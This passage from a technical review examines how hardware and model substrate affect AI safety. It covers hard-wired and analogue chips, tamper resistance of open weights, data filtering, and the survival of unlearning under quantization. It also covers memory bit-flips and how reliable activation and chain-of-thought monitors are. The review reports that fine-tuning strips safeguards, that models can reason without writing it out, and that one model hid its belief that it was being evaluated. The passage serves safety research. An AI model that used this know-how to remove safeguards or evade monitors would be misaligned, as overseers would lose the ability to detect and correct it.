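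Some guarantees therefore need a secret that the hardware holds. A manufacturer can put a private key in a chip, design the chip never to reveal it, and publish the matching public key. Someone elsewhere can then send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signature that only the private key can produce. An emulator could copy the chip's entire design and still fail this test, because the key is not part of the design. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, relies on such a key.

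The signature helps the outsider more than the program, because whoever runs an emulator can alter the program's memory, including the result of any check the program makes. The outsider can rely on the signature only while the key stays in the chip, because an emulator that has the key can produce valid signatures.

### A language model in read-only memory

In February 2026 the Toronto start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip that runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPUs fetch a model's weights from separate memory, whereas the HC1 has them built into its circuits. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), the chip stores the weights in mask ROM, which can't be changed after manufacture. Rewritable SRAM holds the key–value cache and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning.

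The main benefit is speed. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, gives a figure of 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia's own figure for the same model on its H200 GPU is about 230, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Outsiders who tried Taalas's public demonstration got speeds close to Taalas's figure. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions. Neither trial tested safety, and heise online noted that independent benchmarks were not yet available.

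To fit the model on the chip, Taalas compressed its weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. A 3-bit number has only eight possible values, and Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations" compared with the model on GPUs. Other designs that keep weights in read-only memory compress them even further. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would need more than 1,000 square centimetres of silicon, even with advanced manufacturing. The design it proposes restricts each weight to three values, which takes 1.58 bits, and stores two weights per transistor. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on about 8 square centimetres. Bajic attributes this to an undisclosed method that stores four bits and does the related multiplication with a single transistor.

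Safety tests of the original Llama 3.1 8B are therefore weak evidence about the HC1. Like the low-bit copies that Kadadekar and Kaya tested, the HC1 may refuse more often, less often or about as often as the original. Bajic's announcement gives no refusal rates.

However, the compressed model should be fairly easy to test. Bajic told The Next Platform that the design is fully digital, so Taalas could emulate the chip's arithmetic on ordinary computers and measure refusals before making any chips. The results should hold for every card with the same adapters and settings. This is an inference from the design, but a fairly safe one if the chips work correctly.

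### What fixed weights prevent

The base weights are in read-only memory, so an attacker who takes over a server cannot rewrite them, but neither can Taalas correct them. If testers found that the HC1 reliably answered some type of dangerous request, Taalas would need new chips to change the base model. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change between designs, and that Taalas estimates the work takes about two months. OpenAI needed no new hardware when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

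The cost may be a smaller obstacle than the delay. Taalas's vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as obtaining customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) presents a research design that encodes weights in a chip's metal wiring, and reports a 112-fold reduction in the cost of photomasks, the stencils used to print chips. But someone still has to replace the cards already in use, and owners can keep their old ones.

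Adapters offer a quicker way to change the model. With a low-rank adapter, a layer that would have computed Wx computes

y = Wx + BAx,

where W is the fixed matrix of weights and A and B are much smaller matrices that users can train. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. On a GPU, users often add BA to W and store the result. The HC1 cannot do this, so an adapter has to stay in rewritable memory.

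The next layer receives only the sum, so fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals on ordinary hardware, and in principle an adapter could do the same to a model stored in read-only memory. Testing is needed to establish how large an effect the HC1's adapters can have. The fixed weights do make such changes easy to reverse, since removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Taalas could also distribute corrections as adapters, but these would protect only the cards whose operators installed them.

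This combination of fixed weights and rewritable adapters will probably be common. *ROMA* (2025) and *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describe research designs that use it to run models on small devices. A company that wanted to rule out changes through adapters would have to omit or lock the adapter memory, and would lose a selling point.

Taalas's second-generation platform, HC2, is meant to hold larger models, with about 20 billion parameters per chip, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips. Bajic says HC2 will use standard 4-bit formats, which should reduce the loss of quality. In February he planned to deploy a frontier model on it in winter. AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas, add the technology to its AI chip plans and build systems that combine it with AMD's GPUs. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion,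 of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

### A circuit that relied on its chip's quirks

Digital engineers try to make every copy of a chip behave identically. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex dropped that requirement in an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure. He used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit for telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

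According to *evolvable hardware*, a later recollection of the work, the algorithm treated the chip's 1,800-bit configuration as a set of genes. It loaded candidate configurations onto the real chip, measured how well each one distinguished the tones, and bred new candidates from the better ones. After about 3,500 rounds, it had a circuit that worked without a clock, the regular signal digital circuits normally use to keep their steps in order.

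According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), a few of the circuit's cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when those cells were fixed at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through physical effects that a logic diagram leaves out, such as electrical coupling.

Anyone could copy the 1,800 bits exactly, but an emulator that followed the logic diagram would not reproduce the circuit's behaviour. The proof about exact emulation still holds, but the emulated states would have to include physical details such as the voltages in that particular chip. Inspection has the same limit, since an engineer who judged the circuit by its diagram would have dismissed parts that it needed.

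### Mortal computation

In 2022 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed building AI on this kind of dependence. Kleiner quotes his description of learned values that "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Hinton called this mortal computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital models are immortal by comparison, because exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. Mortal computation is attractive because it uses very little power.

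Many analogue designs do their arithmetic with a grid of components called a crossbar. Each weight is a conductance G, which measures how easily current flows through a component, and each input is a voltage V. The current through a component is G times V, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the total on wire i is

I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j.

This multiplies a matrix by a vector, the main operation in a language model, without transferring weights from memory.

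Analogue components vary, so settings trained on one device can produce the wrong weights on another. Suppose a model needs a weight of 0.50, and the component on one device conducts 10% more than its setting. Training on that device would arrive at a setting of about 0.455, since 0.455 × 1.1 is about 0.50. On a second device, where the component conducts 10% less than its setting, the same setting would give a weight of only about 0.41. In a large model, billions of weights would be wrong by different amounts.

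A learning method for such hardware has to work even when these errors are unknown. Ulmann and colleagues describe one called equilibrium propagation. The circuit receives an input and settles freely, then settles again while a weak force nudges its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its component in the two runs. Because both runs use the real components, the learned weights compensate for their errors. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that this adaptation also ties each network to its own hardware.

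The main safety gain would be that a thief could not simply copy the settings and run the model elsewhere, and a dangerous model could not spread through downloads. The protection would not be absolute. Kleiner notes that "mortal" could mean either that a computation goes beyond what a Turing machine does or merely that outsiders do not know all its details. Ulmann and colleagues' review supports the second reading, at least for the functions computed, because idealised analogue and digital computers can compute the same ones and the apparent exceptions disappear once a computation has to tolerate small disturbances. Someone who measured a device accurately enough could therefore emulate it, although measuring billions of components would be very hard. Distillation would be easier because it needs only the device's outputs, but the copy might not inherit the original's safety behaviour.

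Independent testers would need the device itself, and their results would apply only to that device and become less reliable as its components drifted. A saved record of the settings could restore the model only on the same hardware, and only until the drift became too large. Researchers could not run a thousand identical copies to look for rare failures, or compare a model with slightly altered copies of itself, as Kaya did.

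### Current analogue AI chips

Most of the analogue AI work that Ulmann and colleagues describe is less extreme. Running a model can account for more than 90% of its total energy use and cost, so engineers mainly want to use analogue hardware to run networks already trained in software. They write the weights into the analogue components, then fine-tune the network on the specific hardware to correct for errors. They may have to recalibrate or retrain the network later because of drift.

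The developer still has a digital original, which serves as a backup and can be tested by outsiders. A thief can also copy that original, so these chips offer little of the protection that mortal computation would provide. They still share part of mortal computation's testing problem, because the weights on each chip differ slightly from the original and from those on other chips.

Small random differences may do little harm, since random errors as large as those of 4-bit rounding had little effect on average in Kaya's experiments. But errors in analogue chips could be larger or systematic, since drift could push many weights in the same direction. The fine-tuning that corrects them could also weaken refusals. A developer would therefore have good reason to test a sample of finished chips after fine-tuning and again after recalibration.

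Analogue chips are also harder to update and monitor than digital ones. Rewriting wears out resistive memory, a common choice for analogue weights, so frequent safety updates would shorten a chip's life. Converting signals between analogue and digital form can use more energy than the analogue computation. Ulmann and colleagues' ideal chip would therefore convert only the final output, which would leave an ordinary activation probe with no digital activations to read.

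Engineers can reduce the errors by giving each component only a few clearly separated levels, such as 16, and splitting larger numbers among several components. An 8-bit weight, for example, becomes 16h + l, where h and l each fit in one 4-bit component. Ulmann and colleagues discuss this technique for circuits that solve equations, where small errors can grow. Using it in chips for language models would make the models' behaviour more predictable, but would also make their weights easier to read out and copy.

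## Tamper resistance

On ordinary hardware, anyone who has a model's weights can change them, and a little further training is often enough to remove the safeguards the developer trained in. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to remove those safeguards. It depends on the weights, so copying them unchanged to another chip preserves it, though quantization and distillation might not. If the base model's weights are hard-wired into a chip, the chip's owner cannot change them.

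### Resistance as a cost

Researchers usually count the effort in steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define the resistance of weights θ to an attack A as

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε.

Here θ_t stands for the weights after t steps, L measures how far the model still is from the behaviour the attacker wants, and ε is the value of L at which the attacker is satisfied. Attackers can choose their method, so the true resistance is the lowest τ across all methods. Testers can try only some methods, so a published figure is an upper limit on the true resistance, and someone may later find a method with a lower τ.

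The number of steps is only a rough measure of how difficult an attack is, because an attacker also needs data, computing power and expertise. More resistance also stops helping once tampering with the model is harder than the attacker's easiest alternative, which may be to use another open model with weaker safeguards.

Tamper resistance differs from resistance to adversarial prompts, since a model can refuse every cleverly worded request and still lose its refusals after a little fine-tuning. It also differs from keeping the weights secret, which determines whether an attacker can start tampering at all, and from the integrity of stored bits, which means that the weights in memory are still the ones the operator loaded. The integrity of stored bits depends largely on the hardware.

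### Why open weights allow only partial protection

The basic difficulty fits into a short argument:

1. A safeguard stored in a model's weights constrains only people who leave those weights alone.
2. Anyone who downloads open weights can change them.
3. So the safeguard can at most make its own removal expensive.

The first premise is true and, if anything, understates how easily safeguards can be weakened. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode safeguards too. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

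The second premise has practical limits. Fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But once one group has modified a model, it can share the copy with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The premise would no longer hold if a developer kept some of the layers on its own servers or tied the model to particular hardware, but users could then no longer run the whole model independently, so it would not be an open-weight release in the usual sense.

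Some safeguards are probably much harder to remove than others. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If the knowledge was never in the training data, the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which is still possible by changing the weights. How much work that takes depends on the method and has to be measured in experiments.

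### How tamper-resistant training is meant to work

Ordinary safety training looks for weights θ that make a model useful and safe. Tamper-resistant training also considers the weights that an attacker could reach from θ. In outline, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy of the model, checks how safe the copy still is, and adjusts the original to reduce

L_useful(θ) + λ · L_safe(A_k(θ)),

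where A_k(θ) stands for the weights after k steps of the simulated attack and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The hope is to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. A well-known method of this kind is TAR. Casper and colleagues note that such methods train against a narrow class of attacks, which may be why they often fail against others.

Circuit breaking works on activations instead. It trains the model so that harmful requests produce activations at right angles to the original ones, while harmless requests produce nearly the same activations as before. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of harmful material.

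Another approach tries to slow down training. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as ½cw², where c is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηc), so w grows without bound if η is larger than 2/c. Raising the curvature in one direction a hundredfold therefore lowers this limit a hundredfold, and the smaller learning rate slows learning in every other direction.

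*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a method that raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs. It takes under 15 seconds on a 20-billion-parameter model. SpecDef slows ordinary fine-tuning, which makes it useful against accidental damage. But the paper also proves that a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of such methods, including SpecDef, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model.

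Published defences have performed poorly in independent tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while other researchers have found that the best methods last only several hundred steps. The different units may explain some of this gap, since one step uses several examples. But when Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested eight earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B at a high learning rate, the suppressed knowledge returned after an average of only 20 to 66 steps, with TAR lasting longest.

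### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some models agreed to almost anything but had lost most of their ability, which would make them much less useful to an attacker. The paper measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

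Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a more limited test. One kind of tampering raised Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, but to a lesser degree.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already hardened, and only two of the five defences showed any real benefit. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, kept the model's general ability. It reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning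 from 0.35 to 0.26, but the worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR again did slightly better than the others. It lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but had no effect on the other two. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models. CTRL and T-Vaccine had the worst combination of results on the Llama models, where MMLU-Pro scores fell below 0.1 and harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more.

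Small improvements in these StrongREJECT scores are hard to interpret because the scores also depend on the quality of the answers. After tampering, the chat versions of Llama 3 scored higher than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better replies rather than because they refused less. A defence that damages a model's general ability could therefore appear to make it safer.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster reduced the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, none of the tuned defences brought the score below 0.82. Current methods may protect some users from accidents, but a determined attacker can remove them.

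### Models that never learned the material

TamperBench covers only safeguards based on refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the main alternative, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out biology text that might help someone make weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

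The filter used a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strong form removed every document that contained at least two of the keywords, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage that used more specialised text. In the weaker form, a small classifier was applied to the flagged documents from the final stage and about half were kept, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

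The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP-Bio they did much worse, and their scores were close to chance when the answer options were not shown together. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods could resist. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

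O'Brien and colleagues doubt whether 10,000 steps is enough. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They think data could be a bigger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody yet knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

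Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

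Filtering also seems to have little effect on inclinations, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. Distillation also removed knowledge more reliably than inclinations.

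The researchers also tried adding false information about the filtered subjects. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test, perhaps because it taught them to recognise plausible answers.

It is unclear how far these results extend. The models were small and had no chat training. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in an experiment with OpenAI's gpt-oss. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering suppresses knowledge more strongly in larger models, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

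Filtering whole documents also discards useful text, since unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could instead use the excluded data during pretraining to make a model harder to fine-tune on the subject the data covers.

### Equal outputs, unequal resistance

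Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute the central result of *Deep Ignorance*. Using the published models, they found that the filtered model's advantage could shrink, vanish or reverse when they expressed the same function with different weights. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

A toy model from their paper shows how two models with the same outputs can differ in this way. Suppose a model outputs abx, where a and b are weights and x is either 1 or −1, and an attacker wants it to output x. If the first model has a = 0 and b = 1, and the second has a = b = 0, both always output 0, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. With a learning rate of 1, a single step of gradient descent changes the first model's weights to a = b = 1, which makes it output x. The second model never changes, because both of its gradients are zero.

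The toy model proves that missing knowledge does not guarantee slow relearning. The experiment is weaker evidence about filtering in practice. It used three runs of 293 steps each, far fewer than 10,000. On questions outside the fine-tuning data, the filtered model's score rose from 45.3% to 54.0% after the change of weights. That was still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The earlier tests probably overstated how much filtering slows an attacker, but an attacker would still need suitable data, which the experiment supplied.

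### Few developers publish tampering tests

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests of the model after adversarial fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, but six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Developers may have done more than they reported.

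Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the nine models without published tampering tests. A year later, Z.AI and Concordia AI wrote a framework that lists tampering as a risk of open release. It also recommends more cautious capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot add controls to an open model after release.

### Does resistance survive quantization or distillation?

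There is little direct evidence on whether substrate affects tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues write that researchers have not yet studied quantization and distillation adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training, which would mean hardening a model, quantizing or distilling it, and then measuring how much effort it takes to break.

Data filtering should survive quantization, since rounding cannot add knowledge that was never in the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books knew no more about them after quantization to 4 bits. Safeguards that depend on small changes to the weights are less likely to survive, as the same group's work on unlearning showed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also finds that 4-bit rounding brings forgotten knowledge back. Its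 explanation is that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region where the model forgets, and rounding pushes them out of it.

Newer unlearning methods have mixed results. The method in *TULIP* (2026) held up better than its rivals at 8 bits but weakened at 4 bits. *DurableUn* (2026) found that simulated 4-bit rounding undid unlearning. In a test with real quantization software, however, forgotten material did not return at 4 bits, while two methods partly failed at 8 bits. The details of the software evidently matter as much as the number of bits. The method proposed in *DurableUn* survived every format, but its most durable version was only about 4.5% accurate on material the model was supposed to remember.

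*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. It changes the model's activations while the model runs, so rounding cannot erase the change. The method reduced one model's accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 43.1% to 26.5% and lowered its score on a general test by less than one point. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model without the extra step gets the original model back.

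Ordinary refusal training is also sensitive to small disturbances. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Fragile* that Llama 3 8B fulfilled 10.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 21.0% with 4-bit weights, and 25.7% when its activations were also 4-bit. Random noise in the weights raised the rate only to 14.7%, even though it harmed text prediction more than 4-bit weights did. This agrees with Kaya's finding that the pattern of rounding errors matters as well as their size.

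To make refusals sturdier, Liu and colleagues added a short stage of training that estimates the gradient from slightly disturbed copies of the model:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β · v,

where f is the loss, v is a random direction and β is the size of the disturbance. This favours weights whose neighbours are also safe. Most of the improvement came from 100 steps of ordinary safety training beforehand, which reduced the rate with 4-bit weights and activations from 25.7% to 14.7%. The extra stage took about two and a half minutes and lowered it to 12.3%. These experiments concern rounding and noise, and a model that tolerates both could still give way to deliberate fine-tuning.

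A distilled student has new weights, so its tamper resistance depends on how those weights were initialized and trained. A student initialized from an ordinary pretrained model may already contain information that the teacher refuses to give. Random weights contain none of it, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues' distilled students were slower to relearn what the teacher had unlearned.

### Faults in memory

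Weights can also change while a model is running, without training. Most computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and disturbing that charge can flip the bit. Researchers have found that flipping very few bits can remove a model's safety training, though how vulnerable the model is depends on the number format and the memory chip. Hardware matters more for this kind of tampering than for any other. One server may be much easier to corrupt than another that holds the same weights and gives the same answers, and testing those answers would not reveal the difference.

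The standard protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. Take four data bits, d₁ to d₄, and three check bits that record whether certain sums are odd or even:

- p₁ covers d₁, d₂ and d₄.
- p₂ covers d₁, d₃ and d₄.
- p₃ covers d₂, d₃ and d₄.

If d₃ flips, the second and third checks fail while the first still passes. No other single error produces this pattern, so the memory can identify d₃ and flip it back. In general, r check bits produce 2^r patterns of passes and failures. To protect k data bits, there must be one pattern for each possible single error and one for no error, so

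2^r ≥ k + r + 1.

For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough to correct a single error, and an eighth lets the memory detect, but not correct, two errors. The eight check bits add 12.5% to the storage, and larger blocks need a smaller percentage.

On Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU, error correction takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows inference by 3% to 10%. It is off by default, so the operator has to choose to give up that memory and speed for the protection. A company can therefore weaken a model's protection by renting different machines or changing one setting, without changing the model itself.

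Error correction protects a company's service from corrupted weights, but it doesn't stop anyone with permission to change the weights, such as the owner of a downloaded copy, from removing the model's safeguards. When someone loads a fine-tuned model, the memory calculates new check bits for the new weights and treats them as correct. Operators can also periodically compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy and reload them if they differ, which would catch errors too numerous for the check bits to correct. The base model's weights can't be overwritten if they are read-only, as in Taalas's HC1, but any adapters in rewritable memory still need protection.

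## Monitoring a model's text and activations

A model whose weights nobody has altered can still act against its operator's wishes or help someone do harm, so developers also monitor models while they run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

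A change of substrate can defeat a monitor by altering its input in ways that make its verdicts less accurate, or by removing the monitoring hook, the place in the serving software where the monitor gets its data. Researchers have measured monitors' accuracy after several kinds of substrate change. Whether the hook is present depends on who runs the model.

### What different monitors need

The simplest monitors read a model's input and output text, along with actions such as the commands it runs. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

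A text monitor depends little on the substrate, because text has the same format whether it comes from a GPU or a hard-wired chip. A company can keep the same monitor when it changes chips, quantizes the model or replaces it. Duan (2026) notes this advantage in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* but also points out that text monitors cannot read a model's internal state before it answers.

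Monitoring written reasoning requires a model that reasons in text and a serving system that passes that text to the monitor, even if the system hides it from users.

Activation monitors need the most from the system that runs the model. The serving software has to copy out the activations from a particular layer while the model runs, and those activations must represent roughly what they did when the monitor was trained. On a GPU, software can handle this. A chip with hard-wired weights would need a built-in way to read out intermediate results, and the analogue chip that Ulmann and colleagues consider ideal would have no digital activations to read.

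Most activation monitors are probes, but developers also use tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such a tool probably needs retraining when the model's activations change substantially, but the studies of substrate changes described below tested only probes.

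None of these monitors is part of the weights, so a downloaded or stolen copy has no monitor unless whoever runs it adds one. A developer could publish a probe with the weights, since a probe may be only a few thousand numbers, but someone who wanted to misuse the model would have no reason to install it. Evidence that a probe still works after a change is therefore useful only to operators who want to monitor their models.

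### Models that solve problems without writing their reasoning

Written reasoning has been valuable to developers because people and other models can read it directly. Pachocki (2026) writes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI has so far relied on written reasoning along with other evidence. But a monitor can read a model's reasoning only as long as the model writes it out.

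AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had reached at most about six minutes.

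Moving a trained model to another chip should not cause this problem, because the model still does essentially the same computation, but changing its architecture might. Pachocki reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, as does better text prediction during the original training. MoSSAIC counts architecture as part of the substrate, so this would be a substrate change that leaves the hook working but makes the text it supplies less informative.

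Anthropic has found a similar trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that this makes activation monitoring more urgent.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a score from the activations at one layer:

score = w · x + b.

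Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b to get a score. A logistic regression probe, the most common type, converts the score into a probability of harm with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of zero gives a probability of one half, the usual threshold for flagging a prompt.

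Suppose a layer had only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activations of (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is a probability of about 82%. If they changed to (2.5, 2.5), the score would still be 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, because a change at right angles to w doesn't affect a linear probe's score. Real layers have thousands of activations, so they can change in thousands of such directions.

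To train a probe, researchers run a few hundred or more labelled prompts through the model, record the activations and fit w and b. Using the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. A probe that reads 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters needs about eight billion for each token.

Studies usually report a probe's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%.

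### Rounding noise affects the text more than the probe

Rounding varies with the chip, batch size and number format, so a probe in use never receives exactly the activations it was trained on. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) tested how much this matters. It trained 768 probes on three models with four to eight billion parameters, then compared each probe's classifications of the same inputs when the models ran in batches of 4, 8 and 16, in FP32 and two 16-bit formats.

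Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed at the last token of the prompt, and 2.76% changed at the twentieth generated token. Almost all of the changes at the twentieth token came from cases where the two runs had generated different text. In those cases, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the text matched at every position that Khatri checked.

So the probe's classifications are more stable than the text it reads. When only the batch size changed in BF16, the model's first generated token changed for 2.1% of prompts, but the probe's classification of the prompt changed for only 0.14%. The token changes more often because the model selects it from roughly 100,000 candidates, and the top two are often nearly tied. The probe makes a yes-or-no decision, and most prompts score far from its threshold.

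The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, so the right answer depended on the prompt and not on what the model wrote next. The changed verdicts went almost equally in both directions (6,671 and 6,813), and errors and corrections nearly cancelled out. Accuracy at the twentieth token changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes. In a safety monitor that judges replies, some changes would be correct, because a reply that refuses and one that complies should get different verdicts.

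Khatri suggests that operators who probe generated text use batch-invariant kernels, or run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings and probe the activations from that run. A 32-bit format (FP32) also helps. Changing only the batch size in FP32 changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

One combination, Gemma 3 4B in the 16-bit format FP16, failed completely. Some of the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number that FP16 can represent. All the activations recorded from the middle of the network onwards became invalid, so probes there could not work. Monitoring software can easily detect this failure if it checks for invalid numbers.

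The study is weaker evidence about chips than about batch size and precision. Khatri ran the two larger models in FP32 on one type of Nvidia GPU and in 16-bit formats on another, so the chip and the format changed together. Results were similar whether or not the GPU changed, but this doesn't isolate the chip's effect. Real safety probes may also be more sensitive to such changes, since they face harder cases and have to keep false alarms rare.

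### Quantization and fine-tuning

Quantization changes activations more than rounding noise does, but fine-tuning is a much bigger problem for probes. In June 2026, Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested them, unchanged, on quantized and fine-tuned versions of the models. Depending on the method, AUC dropped by at least five points in 0.8% to 3.3% of the quantized cases and in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuned ones. It fell below 70, which Duan considers unusable, in none of the 840 quantized cases and in 13.75% of the fine-tuned ones.

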